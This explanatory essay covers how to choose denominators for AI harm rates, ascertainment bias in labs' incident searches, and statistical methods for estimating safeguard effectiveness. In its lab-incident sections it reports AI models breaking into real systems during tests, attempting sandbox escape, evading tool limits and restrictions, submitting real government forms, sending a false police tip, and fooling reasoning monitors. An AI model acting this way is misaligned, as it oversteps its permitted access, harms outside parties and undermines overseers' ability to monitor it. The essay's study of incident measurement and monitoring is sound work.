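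A city planner might prefer to count only the miles that carry a passenger, since robotaxis often drive empty to their next customer and the city has to deal with crashes on those trips too. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, which would fit the share of empty cars among its crashes, its 64 crashes over 25 million passenger-carrying miles would come to 2.6 per million, or 37% below the human rate instead of 68%. The comparison is rough, because people also make some trips only to fetch someone else.

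### Conversations about self-harm

Outsiders can't directly measure how much people use chatbots, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate both exposure and harm. They estimated that at-risk conversations in the US rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and bad responses from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.67, so bad responses per at-risk conversation fell to 1.67 / 3, or 0.56, of the earlier level.

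*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), an April draft of the same research, sorts such results into four categories called trajectories.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

An Escalating harm needs urgent action. A Concentrating harm affects fewer people but affects them more severely, so Mengesha and colleagues recommend protection aimed at that group. The self-harm estimate falls under Mitigating, and they acknowledge that total harm can still grow under that label, as it does here.

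The Mitigating label's weight of 58.6% is easy to misread. It means that the harm rate fell in roughly 85% of the simulation's draws, provided exposure rose in nearly all of them. The simulation drew many random values for the four estimates and recorded the trajectory that each draw produced. The method then reduced the weights to the extent that the draws disagreed about direction. If the harm rate falls in 85% of the draws and rises in 15%, the four trajectories share only the difference, 70%, and the other 30% goes to "unclassifiable". Mitigating gets 85% of that 70%, or about 60%.

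The fall itself contains less information than it seems to. Nobody counted 4 million bad responses. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied their estimate of exposure by figures for how often OpenAI's models respond badly, so dividing by exposure simply undoes the multiplication:

harm rate = (exposure × share of bad responses) / exposure = share of bad responses

The drop from 60% to 33% therefore comes from OpenAI's own results, and would have been the same if at-risk conversations had grown to 6 million or to 60 million. The exposure estimate affects the calculated total harm and the conclusion that use is rising, but it provides no independent evidence that chatbots became safer.

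OpenAI's results also come from unusually hard tests. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that OpenAI picks test conversations that are highly likely to produce bad responses, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". On more than 1,000 such conversations about suicide and self-harm, 23% of the older GPT-5's responses and 9% of the updated model's fell short. These rates are close to the 20% and 8% that Mengesha and colleagues used. Applying failure rates like these to ordinary conversations probably greatly overestimates harm.

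The trend may hold despite this problem. If the tests exaggerated failure tenfold in both years, the true numbers of bad responses would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the rate would still have fallen to 0.56 of its former level. OpenAI also estimates that the update and other new safeguards cut bad responses about self-harm by 65% in real use, close to the 61% fall on the hard tests. Both figures come from the company. I trust the direction of the change much more than the estimate of 4 million bad responses.

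### Users, conversations, messages and attempts

The estimate started with a figure from the same OpenAI page, which reports that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, that small share comes to 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Both numbers are correct, and both measure exposure, meaning how many people brought the subject to ChatGPT, not how many of them it harmed.

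OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This share is smaller than the 0.15% of users, even though the user figure counts only explicit signs. A single conversation with explicit signs puts a user in the 0.15%, but the same user may send dozens of other messages that week about recipes or homework.

A share of users is easy to confuse with a share of conversations. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports the 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations, then multiplies it by 800 million users to get 1.2 million conversations. Suppose each user has ten conversations a week, and each of the 1.2 million people at risk has two about suicide. There would then be 2.4 million such conversations out of 8 billion, or 0.03%. The article's count would be half the true number, and its share would be five times too high.

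A made-up example shows how much the choice of unit matters. In one week, a chatbot has a million users, and 1,500 of them have two conversations each about suicide. It responds badly in 300 of those conversations, each with a different person.

| Divide the 300 by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 50 million | 1 in 167,000 |
| All conversations | 10 million | 1 in 33,000 |
| All users | 1 million | 1 in 3,300 |
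| Conversations about suicide | 3,000 | 1 in 10 |
| People who had those conversations | 1,500 | 1 in 5 |

A company defending its chatbot would probably quote the top row, and someone suing the company would quote the bottom one. To judge a safeguard against this harm, an analyst should divide by conversations about suicide, because a request for help with algebra gives the chatbot no chance to encourage self-harm. If algebra requests doubled, the rates in the top two rows would fall, even though the chatbot still failed in one in ten conversations about suicide.

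The narrower unit is harder to measure, because somebody has to find the relevant conversations. Suppose 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 1,450 messages, and more than two thirds of those will be mistakes. If it wrongly flags two in a thousand, the total rises to about 2,450, even though what users write hasn't changed. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and warns that small differences in method can greatly change its figures.

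For deliberate misuse, the natural unit is the attempt, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon. But one person can make many attempts. If a filter lets through 2% of them and each try is independent, someone who rewords the request 50 times will succeed with probability

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

A company could correctly report that its filter stops 98% of attempts even if most people who keep trying eventually get what they want. Counting people instead of attempts would reveal this, but only if the company could tell which attempts came from the same person.

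Medicine has a similar choice. Santoro describes three possible denominators for harm from AI in hospitals:

- Every output of the model, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can generate hundreds.
- Every decision in which the AI makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Most electronic records don't mark these decisions, but better logging could fix that.
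- Every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. This is the easiest to estimate, but it counts a trivial use of AI the same as one that settled the diagnosis.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have one encounter, each encounter involves five AI-assisted decisions and 200 model outputs, and ten patients are harmed. The harm rate is 1 in 100 encounters, 1 in 500 decisions or 1 in 20,000 outputs. Santoro argues that each choice of denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. The decision seems the best unit for most safeguards, because that is where a bad recommendation can change a patient's care. But a patient deciding whether to accept AI-assisted treatment would still want the rate per encounter.

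### When nobody measures exposure

For many kinds of harm, no one has counted the opportunities for it to occur, so analysts use a proxy, something measurable that they hope rises and falls with exposure. A proxy can be far too large or too small and still give the right trend. If it equals k times the true exposure, the calculated rate is the true rate divided by k, and k cancels out of the ratio between two years' rates as long as it stays the same. Waymo's paid rides, which grew from about 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 450,000 in December, are a reasonable proxy for its mileage if the average trip length stays about the same.

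Stars on GitHub, which programmers use to bookmark code projects, would be a poor measure of how much deepfake tools are used. People who star a project may never run it, one person who does run it can make thousands of fakes, and many fakes come from commercial apps that aren't on GitHub. Stars also accumulate, since few people remove them. If a tool gains 10,000 stars and causes 100 incidents every year, incidents per star will fall by two thirds between the first year and the third, even if use and harm stay the same.

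Counting the organizations that have adopted a system doesn't measure how much they use it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. Once nearly every company has the software, the number of adopters can't rise much further, even if the software screens many more applicants.

Mengesha and colleagues faced the same difficulty with wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. In the last good survey they found, from 2020, 54 of 268 American cities used the technology. They extended earlier trends to estimate that the share of jurisdictions using it rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024. Over about the same period, police searches on one commercial service doubled. Each of these arrests starts with a search, so counting jurisdictions probably misses most of the growth in exposure.

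Deepfake investment scams show how much the choice of proxy can change the result. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud of all kinds in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, a rise of about 50%. The number of American adults who use the internet hardly changed, so complaints per internet user also rose by about 50%. But according to one industry figure, deepfake fraud attempts on call centers increased by 1,300%, to 14 times their earlier level. Dividing complaints by those attempts makes the harm rate fall by almost 90%. Neither denominator is suitable, because most internet users may never see such a scam and people don't buy fake investments through call centers. Mengesha and colleagues rightly declined to classify either this harm or the wrongful arrests.

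### Testing a denominator

A good denominator counts opportunities for the particular harm and matches the numerator in place, time and definition. The analyst chooses it before knowing the result.

Even when incidents are divided by miles, it is easy to match the two incorrectly. For all driverless cars in the US, Mengesha and colleagues divided the incidents reported to NHTSA by an estimate of total mileage. In their April draft, the rate fell from 6.7 per million miles in 2024 to 6.3 in 2025, a drop of 7%. In the revised version, it fell from 9.4 to 5.4, a drop of 42%. The incident counts barely differed between versions, but the mileage changed because the draft treated an industry association's figure of 145 million miles as a single year's driving, while the revision treated it as a running total.

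The definition of an incident also changed in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report the slightest contacts. The reports for 2025 therefore cover a narrower range of events than those for 2024, which may account for some of the 42%.

The timing of the choice matters because an analyst can often find a denominator to support either conclusion. The April draft classified chatbots and self-harm as Escalating, the opposite of the later verdict. It measured exposure as the number of Americans who turn to chatbots for emotional support, which it estimated from a survey of people who used ChatGPT to learn new things or for entertainment. That number rose from 64 million to 88 million. The draft measured harm using the OECD monitor's matching entries, in which the estimated number of people harmed rose from at most 17 to at least 100,000. When Mengesha and colleagues switched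 to at-risk conversations and OpenAI's test results, the harm rate fell.

The later version is better, because looking for entertainment is a poor proxy for seeking help, and the monitor's entries included stories about general patterns. Nothing suggests that the method was changed to get a different answer. But someone who wanted to alarm or reassure people about chatbots could have stopped at whichever version supported their view. An analyst can guard against this by stating the numerator and denominator before calculating, or by publishing the results for every reasonable choice.

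The robotaxi study does fairly well here, because Teoh and Kidd had already judged crash narratives and calculated crashes per mile in a 2017 study of Google's self-driving cars, the project that became Waymo. They could not have picked that approach to suit later crashes. However, they made two changes to how they judged the narratives. In 2017 they asked whether a crash probably met the legal threshold for a police report. In the new study they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, which probably excludes more of Waymo's crashes. They also added the "maybe" category, and counting those crashes raised Waymo's rate.

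## Do closely monitored labs look more dangerous because they find more?

Waymo had to report any contact its cars made, so it could not lower its reported crash rate by looking less carefully. AI labs, however, find many of their incidents by searching their own logs, and they decide how hard to search. When recorded incidents differ because some people looked harder than others, statisticians call it *ascertainment bias*.

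Suppose two labs each run their models 5 million times in a year, and each has 10 harmful events per million runs, or 50 in total. Lab A reviews a random half of its runs, and Lab B reviews a random 2%. If reviewers recognize every harm they see, and nobody else finds any, Lab A will find 25 harmful events on average and Lab B will find one.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 million | 5 million |
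| Harmful events | 50 | 50 |
| Share of runs reviewed | 50% | 2% |
| Events reported | 25 | 1 |
| Reports per million runs | 5 | 0.2 |
| Reports per million reviewed runs | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two labs have the same number of runs and 50 incidents each, but Lab A has a 50% chance of reporting each incident and Lab B has a 2% chance. On average, Lab A will look 25 times as dangerous as Lab B. Dividing reported incidents by total runs doesn't help, because the labs differ only in their reporting probability. Dividing by reviewed runs gives the right answer. Lab B also has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding no incidents, in which case it could honestly announce that it knew of none.

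### Hospitals that scan for blood clots

The best measurements of this bias come from surgery. Patients can develop blood clots in their veins after an operation, and a clot that travels to the lungs can kill. By 2013, clot rates were widely published as a measure of hospital quality in the United States, and payment programs were about to use them. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (2013), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues tested whether the measure penalized hospitals that looked for clots more often.

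The study used insurance claims from Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers older people, for 954,926 surgical discharges at 2,786 hospitals. It counted clots and the scans that could detect them, then divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned. The group with the lowest scanning rate did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The group with the highest rate did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for the patients' level of risk.

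Hospitals that seemed better by other measures had higher rates of blood clots. Bilimoria and colleagues scored hospitals on their size, accreditations and quality programs. The top quarter followed the rules for preventing clots slightly more often than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8).

The extra clots that routine scans find are probably real. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis*, the plan for a later study, cites research on injured patients who had an ultrasound scan every week. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots that the scans found. A hospital that scanned only when a doctor suspected a clot would have missed those, and its record would have looked much better.

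The hospital study can't prove that scanning explains the whole gap. Hospitals with more clots need more scans, and large, highly accredited hospitals may take sicker patients than the adjustment allowed for. But if the clot rate were a good measure of care, hospitals with better prevention should not have had worse rates. According to MDedge, Bilimoria and colleagues concluded that the measure in effect reflected how much hospitals scanned. A hospital could improve its score by scanning less, and a patient who chose by score might end up at the hospital that checks least for clots.

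Dividing by the number of scans doesn't fix the problem for the hospitals. Those that scanned least found about one clot for every 6 scans, and those that scanned most found one for every 12, so the hospitals that scanned least now look twice as bad. Doctors presumably scan the patients they are most worried about first, so each further scan is less likely to find anything. Dividing worked for the two labs because they picked their runs at random.

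Anthropic's searches of its own logs show how large this effect can be. In July 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained access to real outside systems, a rate of 21 per million transcripts. Anthropic later discovered that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of 0.008 per million. The rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely.

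### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Citing unnamed sources, Mills took the number of incidents as a sign that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew.

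The total includes failed and successful attempts, in both tests and real use. In some tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. Both companies were also looking unusually hard for incidents, because OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and other disclosures had followed.

Mills added a qualification. Labs conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad behavior can produce tens of thousands of incidents. That is correct, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. If there were 20,000 incidents in 500,000 runs, the rate would be

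20,000 / 500,000 = 4%

or one run in 25. Few people would accept that from an accounting program.

Nobody outside the companies knows the right denominator. The same 20,000 incidents would be 0.4% of 5 million runs, or 0.004% of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. Neither percentage would be a proper harm rate, because the incidents come from at least two companies, some come from real use, and a single run can contain several incidents.

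The only measured rate in Mills's report comes from the safety document that Anthropic published with its Opus 5.5 model. The model tried to escape from its sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic emphasized that these were adversarial experiments, in which the model could not solve its task without escaping. Even at that rate, 500,000 runs would produce only 7,500 attempts, so the labs' 20,000 incidents must reflect more runs, many other kinds of behavior, or both. The labs did count other kinds, including website hijacking and attempts to avoid monitoring.

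### Stress tests and ordinary use

The 1.5% is the chance that the model tries to escape when given a task it can't otherwise finish. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often people give it such tasks, which is presumably rare. Combining test runs with ordinary runs produces a number that mostly reflects how much the lab tests.

Suppose a lab runs a model a million times in a year. In 10,000 of those runs, the lab stress-tests the model by deliberately tempting it, and the model tries to escape 1.5% of the time. In the other 990,000, which are ordinary use, it tries to escape once in 100,000 runs. That makes about 150 attempts in stress tests and 10 in ordinary use, or 160 per million runs. The next year the lab is more careful and does 20,000 stress tests and 980,000 ordinary runs. The model behaves exactly as before, but the combined rate nearly doubles to about 310 per million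 because of the extra stress tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the runs lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The result is alarming as a measure of what this model did in a hacking exercise without safeguards, but it is easy to misread as the rate at which ordinary conversations go wrong.

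Stress tests are much better for comparing models, because they can give every model the same opportunity to do harm. Anthropic recreated elements of its break-ins as a test, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Neither rate predicts behavior in ordinary use, but the gap is evidence that the newer models are less reckless. One weakness of this evidence is that the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

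Incident databases don't always separate research findings from real-world incidents. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), which covers Anthropic's own research in which a model resorted to blackmail and cheating in high-pressure simulations. The entry notes that no real-world harm occurred. A lab that never did the research would have no such entry.

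### What can a reader infer from silence?

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, described four kinds of behavior: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins.

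*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department did not process any of them.

In another case, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip arrived on July 18, went into spam and never reached the staff who vet such information. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. If Anthropic had not looked, the tip would probably have stayed in spam, and no database would have an entry for it.

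The police called the delay "unacceptable", perhaps fairly, but a lab that never searched its logs would have avoided the criticism. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when the company knew can be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

A lab that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, may not have looked for any, or may have kept the results to itself. *Whose Risks Count?* suggests that companies rarely volunteer such information. The study compared 1,901 incidents from public databases with the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

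Bayes' theorem shows how little a reader can learn from silence at that level of reporting. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a certain lab has had an incident like Anthropic's, and that a lab with such an incident has a 2% chance of disclosing it. If the lab is silent, the probability that it had one is

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) = 49.5%

The silence barely changes the probability of an incident. If you knew instead that the lab searched all its logs and would disclose an incident 90% of the time, silence would lower the probability to 9%. The 2% is probably too low for this purpose, because companies write securities filings for investors and may disclose incidents elsewhere. But a reader who doesn't know how thoroughly a lab searches for incidents should not treat its silence as evidence of safety. If anything, Anthropic's disclosure should raise a reader's estimate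 of the probability that silent labs building and testing similar agents have had incidents.

Monitoring can also vary within one company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through platforms for collecting human feedback, where the bioweapon filters did not run between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged messages, so a count of flagged messages from those platforms would have been zero whatever people typed.

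So a reader needs to know what a lab recorded and who read it. The office of US Rep. Casar published a letter asking Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests in which the break-ins occurred, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs.

### Whose model gets named

Logs also affect which companies appear in incident records. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used or may have used AI, listed 289 attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026. It names the AI model in 119 of them (41%).

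A hacker who uses a chatbot over the internet leaves a record on the provider's computers. The website grades an attack as "confirmed" if, for example, the provider states that the attacker used AI and has supporting usage data. Providers publish such cases regularly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious activity the company disrupted on its service between December 2025 and August 2026. Nobody can compile the same report about a model that a hacker has downloaded and runs at home.

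Suppose hackers carry out 100 attacks with a monitored chatbot and 100 with a downloaded model. The chatbot's provider identifies 40 of the first group from its logs, and investigators identify the model used in 5 of the second group from traces left behind. The monitored chatbot would account for 40 of the 45 attacks with an identified model, or 89%, even though hackers used both equally often. An analyst who put that share into the screening formula with a coverage of 50% would conclude that monitoring had made attacks eight times as common.

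The real record probably has a bias of this kind, although its size is unknown because 170 attacks have no named model. The people who run the site found only one independent publisher for 201 of the 289 attacks, so many entries might not exist if one company had kept quiet. They warn that their counts "show what got noticed and written up".

### More searching or more harm?

A lab may also report more incidents because it causes more harm. Labs with the most capable agents may give them longer and riskier tasks, and companies often start searching because something has already gone wrong. Ascertainment bias would not explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse than newer models in Anthropic's tests, since all the models faced the same situations. In the example of the two labs, reports of 25 and 1 would also be expected if both labs had reviewed half their runs and Lab A were 25 times as dangerous.

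The severity of incidents can help distinguish closer monitoring from a rising harm rate. People tend to notice serious harm without a special search, so when a lab starts looking harder, most of the extra findings should be minor. If the harm rate is rising, serious incidents should increase too. Anthropic's October cases fit the first pattern. But the fourth break-in happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August, so even serious incidents can stay hidden if nobody reads the logs.

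Reviewing the same share of runs at each lab, chosen at random, would give better evidence. Reviewers would need about 2.4 million transcripts from each lab to have an 80% chance of telling a lab with 10 harmful events per million runs from one with 20, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. People could not read that many, but AI models can. In Anthropic's wider search, Claude reviewed all 9.2 million transcripts that an automated first scan had picked out for signs of internet access.

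Random samples can also show what a targeted search misses. Anthropic's first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts, which was sensible because a model can't break into an outside system without a connection to it. But if reviewers checked 300,000 of those transcripts at random and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 10 per million, so there could still be up to about 4,700 missed incidents.

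Equal review rates don't make two labs' incident counts comparable if one lab's reviewers are easier to fool. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An auditor could check for this by mixing the same hundred known bad transcripts into each lab's logs and counting how many its reviewers catch. To compare one lab over time, the auditor could run the lab's newest monitor over both new transcripts and any old ones the lab has kept, so that an improvement in the monitor isn't mistaken for worse behavior by the model.

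Outside auditors can create the same bias if they examine only some labs. The 9 bad runs out of 43 are on record because the UK institute tested Mythos 5, and a lab that refuses outside testing has no such figure. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks to investigate the four break-ins. METR may well find more, which would make Anthropic look worse compared with labs that have invited no outside evaluators.

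The fairest comparison would put every lab's models through the same tests. Anthropic (2026) did something like this in the summer, running one set of simulations on models from six labs. Six of the 14 models it lists are its own, so Anthropic's models would account for 43% of the cases even if every model misbehaved equally often in the same number of runs. It would be better for an auditor that doesn't compete with the labs to run the tests, draw random samples of each lab's ordinary use, and report the rates of misbehavior in tests and in ordinary use separately.

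## How can a safeguard's effect be estimated from incident data?

A safeguard's effect depends on how the harm rate with the safeguard compares with the rate the same use would have had without it. Logs and incident reports can supply only the first rate, because nobody can rerun the real conversations without the safeguard. An analyst has to find a substitute for the second rate.

The best way to estimate what the harm rate would have been without a safeguard is a randomized rollout, in which a company turns on a new filter for a random half of its users. Apart from chance, the two halves will have the same mix of ages, habits and intentions, so the rate in the unfiltered half is a fair estimate of what the filtered half's rate would have been without the filter. If 5 million unfiltered sessions lead to 50 harms and 5 million filtered sessions lead to 25, the filter's estimated effectiveness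 is 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, the company would need about 4.7 million sessions in each half, which it could reach within a day if its chatbot is popular.

The company should randomize users, not sessions, because a user the filter blocks could otherwise open a new session and get the unfiltered model. Reviewers should search both groups' transcripts equally hard, preferably without knowing which group a transcript came from. Some companies may not want to withhold a safeguard they believe in, but they often release new features gradually, and they could choose at random who gets the safeguard first.

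In a laboratory, testers can run the same conversations with and without the safeguard. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes a test of SHIELD, a program that supervises companion chatbots. Of 498 test conversations, 64 had concerning content without SHIELD and 26 with it, a 59% reduction. The reduction ranged from 50% to 79% depending on which model SHIELD was supervising. SHIELD also wrongly flagged 22 of 433 acceptable conversations. But a test like this can't show how often real users have such conversations or how many users come to harm.

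Most safeguards reach everyone without an experiment. Analysts then have to imitate one with whatever data they can get.

### Comparing rates

An analyst who has incident counts and exposure for use with and without the safeguard can divide incidents by exposure for each and compare the rates. However, the two kinds of use may differ in ways other than the safeguard. Poisson regression, a standard method for modeling counts, can adjust for the recorded differences.

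The analyst first sorts the data into small groups, such as medical questions from adults in Brazil in March with the filter on. For each group, the analyst needs the number of incidents (Y), the number of sessions (X), whether the safeguard was on (S, which is 1 or 0) and any other characteristics that affect risk (Z). The model is

log E[Y] = log X + α + βS + γZ

Here E[Y] means the expected number of incidents, not effectiveness. Statisticians call log X the *offset*. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the sessions doubles the expected incidents. Turning the safeguard on adds β to log E[Y], which multiplies the harm rate by e^β. Effectiveness is therefore 1 − e^β. If β is −0.69, e^β is about 0.5 and the safeguard prevents about half the harm.

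Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car that is about to hit something, shows how much the adjustment can matter. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety agency, matched police crash reports to the mileage of individual vehicles. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) gives these totals.

| | With automatic braking | Without it |
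|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |
| Crashes into the car ahead | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Rate per million miles | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| Crashes in which another car struck it from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Rate per million miles | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Simple division suggests that automatic braking prevents 58% of crashes into the car ahead. After adjusting for model year, calendar year, state and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet, PARTS estimated 50% (95% confidence interval: 47% to 53%). Much of the gap probably arises because cars with automatic braking tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons too.

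The adjustment corrects only for the variables in Z. PARTS could not link mileage to the driver's age or to wet roads. It also didn't know whether drivers had switched the automatic braking off, so the 50% is the effect of owning a car with the feature, whether or not it was on. An AI company would have the same problem if it sold a model with a filter that business customers could disable and didn't record which ones did.

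Like the screening method, the regression also counts any effect of the safeguard on reporting as an effect on harm.

Poisson regression assumes that incidents happen independently, so it overstates the precision of an estimate when many incidents come from one trick posted online. When Abraham and colleagues fitted a Poisson model to monthly deepfake incidents, the counts varied almost twice as much as the model allowed. They switched to a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation.

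### Sampling ordinary sessions

A case–control study requires the analyst to classify only a sample of sessions, rather than every session as a regression does. The analyst collects the known incidents (the cases), draws a random sample of ordinary sessions from the logs (the controls), and checks which cases and controls had the safeguard.

Take the earlier example in which 95 million of 100 million sessions ran on safety-trained models, with 190 incidents among them and 50 among the rest. A random sample of 2,000 sessions would include about 1,900 with safety training and 100 without. Then

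E = 1 − (190/50) / (1,900/100) = 1 − 3.8/19 = 80%

This is the screening method, except that the analyst estimates coverage from a sample instead of using a published figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 86%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 incidents and 100 controls without safety training, so drawing more controls could narrow the interval.

People can read 2,240 transcripts, though not 100 million. They could note what each user asked about and whether the user seemed to be a child, then compare similar sessions with and without the safeguard. They might find, for example, that sessions without the safeguard included far more requests for help with crime.

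The controls must represent all the use that could have led to the incidents. One company's logs don't include sessions on models that people run at home. If the company deletes logs after 30 days but takes six months to learn of an incident, the controls will come from a different period than the cases. The case-control design suits questions within one company, such as whether customers who loosened a filter had more incidents than those who didn't.

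### When nobody knows the exposure

Outsiders can seldom sample a company's logs. Vaccine researchers, road safety researchers and drug regulators have faced a similar problem, and have used other bad events as the comparison instead of ordinary use. If the safeguard doesn't affect those events, and they happen in proportion to use, the share of them that involved safeguarded systems is roughly the share of all use that was safeguarded. The calculation is the same as in a case–control study, with the comparison events in place of the sampled sessions.

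In the test-negative design, vaccine researchers enroll and test everyone who comes to a clinic with certain symptoms, such as those of flu. Those who test positive are the cases, and those who test negative, and so have some other illness, are the comparison group. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* gives effectiveness as one minus the ratio of the odds of vaccination among the cases to the odds in the comparison group. The estimate is valid only if the vaccine has no effect on the other illnesses that cause the same symptoms.

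Everyone in the study sought care, which removes a common source of bias. *Estimating protection afforded by prior infection in preventing reinfection* calls this a key strength because vaccinated and unvaccinated people may differ in how readily they see a doctor.

For AI, a complaint could be the equivalent of a clinic visit. Suppose a chatbot's business customers decide whether to use a filter against dangerous medical advice, and nobody knows how many sessions had it on. Users complain about 500 medical answers. Doctors review these answers without knowing which came from sessions with the filter on, and find that 100 were dangerous and 400 were fine.

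| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 40 | 60 |
| Harmless answers | 280 | 120 |

Effectiveness is 1 − (40/60) / (280/120), or 71%. If users with the filter were twice as likely to complain about any problem, the counts in the left column would double to 80 and 560, and the result would still be 71%.

The estimate is wrong if the filter changes the number of harmless answers that people complain about. If the filter also blocked half of those answers, there would have been 560 without that blocking instead of 280, and the filter's true effectiveness would be 86%. If the doctors counted needless refusals as harmless answers, the estimate would be too high, because the filter would be adding to the comparison events.

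The test-negative design also fails if the two groups differ in what they complain about. *COVID‐19 vaccination status and testing rates in Finland* warns of bias when vaccinated and unvaccinated people seek tests differently, though not for objective outcomes such as admission to intensive care. The design also covers only harm that someone notices. *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources* points out that the traditional version measures protection against illness with symptoms, not against infection. Applying the design to AI complaints would be very new, and *The need for a clinical case definition in test-negative design studies* advises researchers to re-examine whether the design is suitable for each new use.

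Road safety researchers often have crash records but no mileage data. In a method called quasi-induced exposure, they use crashes that a driver did nothing to cause to measure how much that kind of driver was on the road. *Sex Differences in the Amount and Patterns of Car-Driving Exposure in Spain* describes these blameless drivers as having had the "misfortune" to be in the wrong place at the wrong time, so they should represent everyone driving there and then. *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* notes that the method needs only a crash database.

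For automatic braking, the comparison event is being struck from behind, since a car's own brakes should have little to do with whether the driver behind stops in time. The crash counts in the table above give

E = 1 − (6,104/5,213) / (25,925/10,502) = 53%

After the same adjustments, PARTS estimated the figure at 48%, close to the 50% it got from real mileage. This agreement is unusually good evidence for a method that doesn't use a denominator.

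PARTS also used the mileage to check the method's main assumption, that automatic braking does not affect how often a car is struck from behind. After adjustment, cars with automatic braking were struck from behind about 6% less often per mile, so the assumption was slightly off. Correcting for the 6% raises the estimate from 48% to 51%. The 6% is uncertain, because another version of the analysis gave a result consistent with no difference.

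The comparison event must also come from the same kind of use as the harm. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) applied the method to 7.7 million vehicles in crashes and estimated that automatic braking was 49% effective against crashes into the car ahead. PARTS was more cautious about lane-keeping systems because cars tend to run off the road in rural areas with high speed limits. Rear-end crashes make up a smaller share of the total in those areas, so being struck from behind is a weaker guide to exposure.

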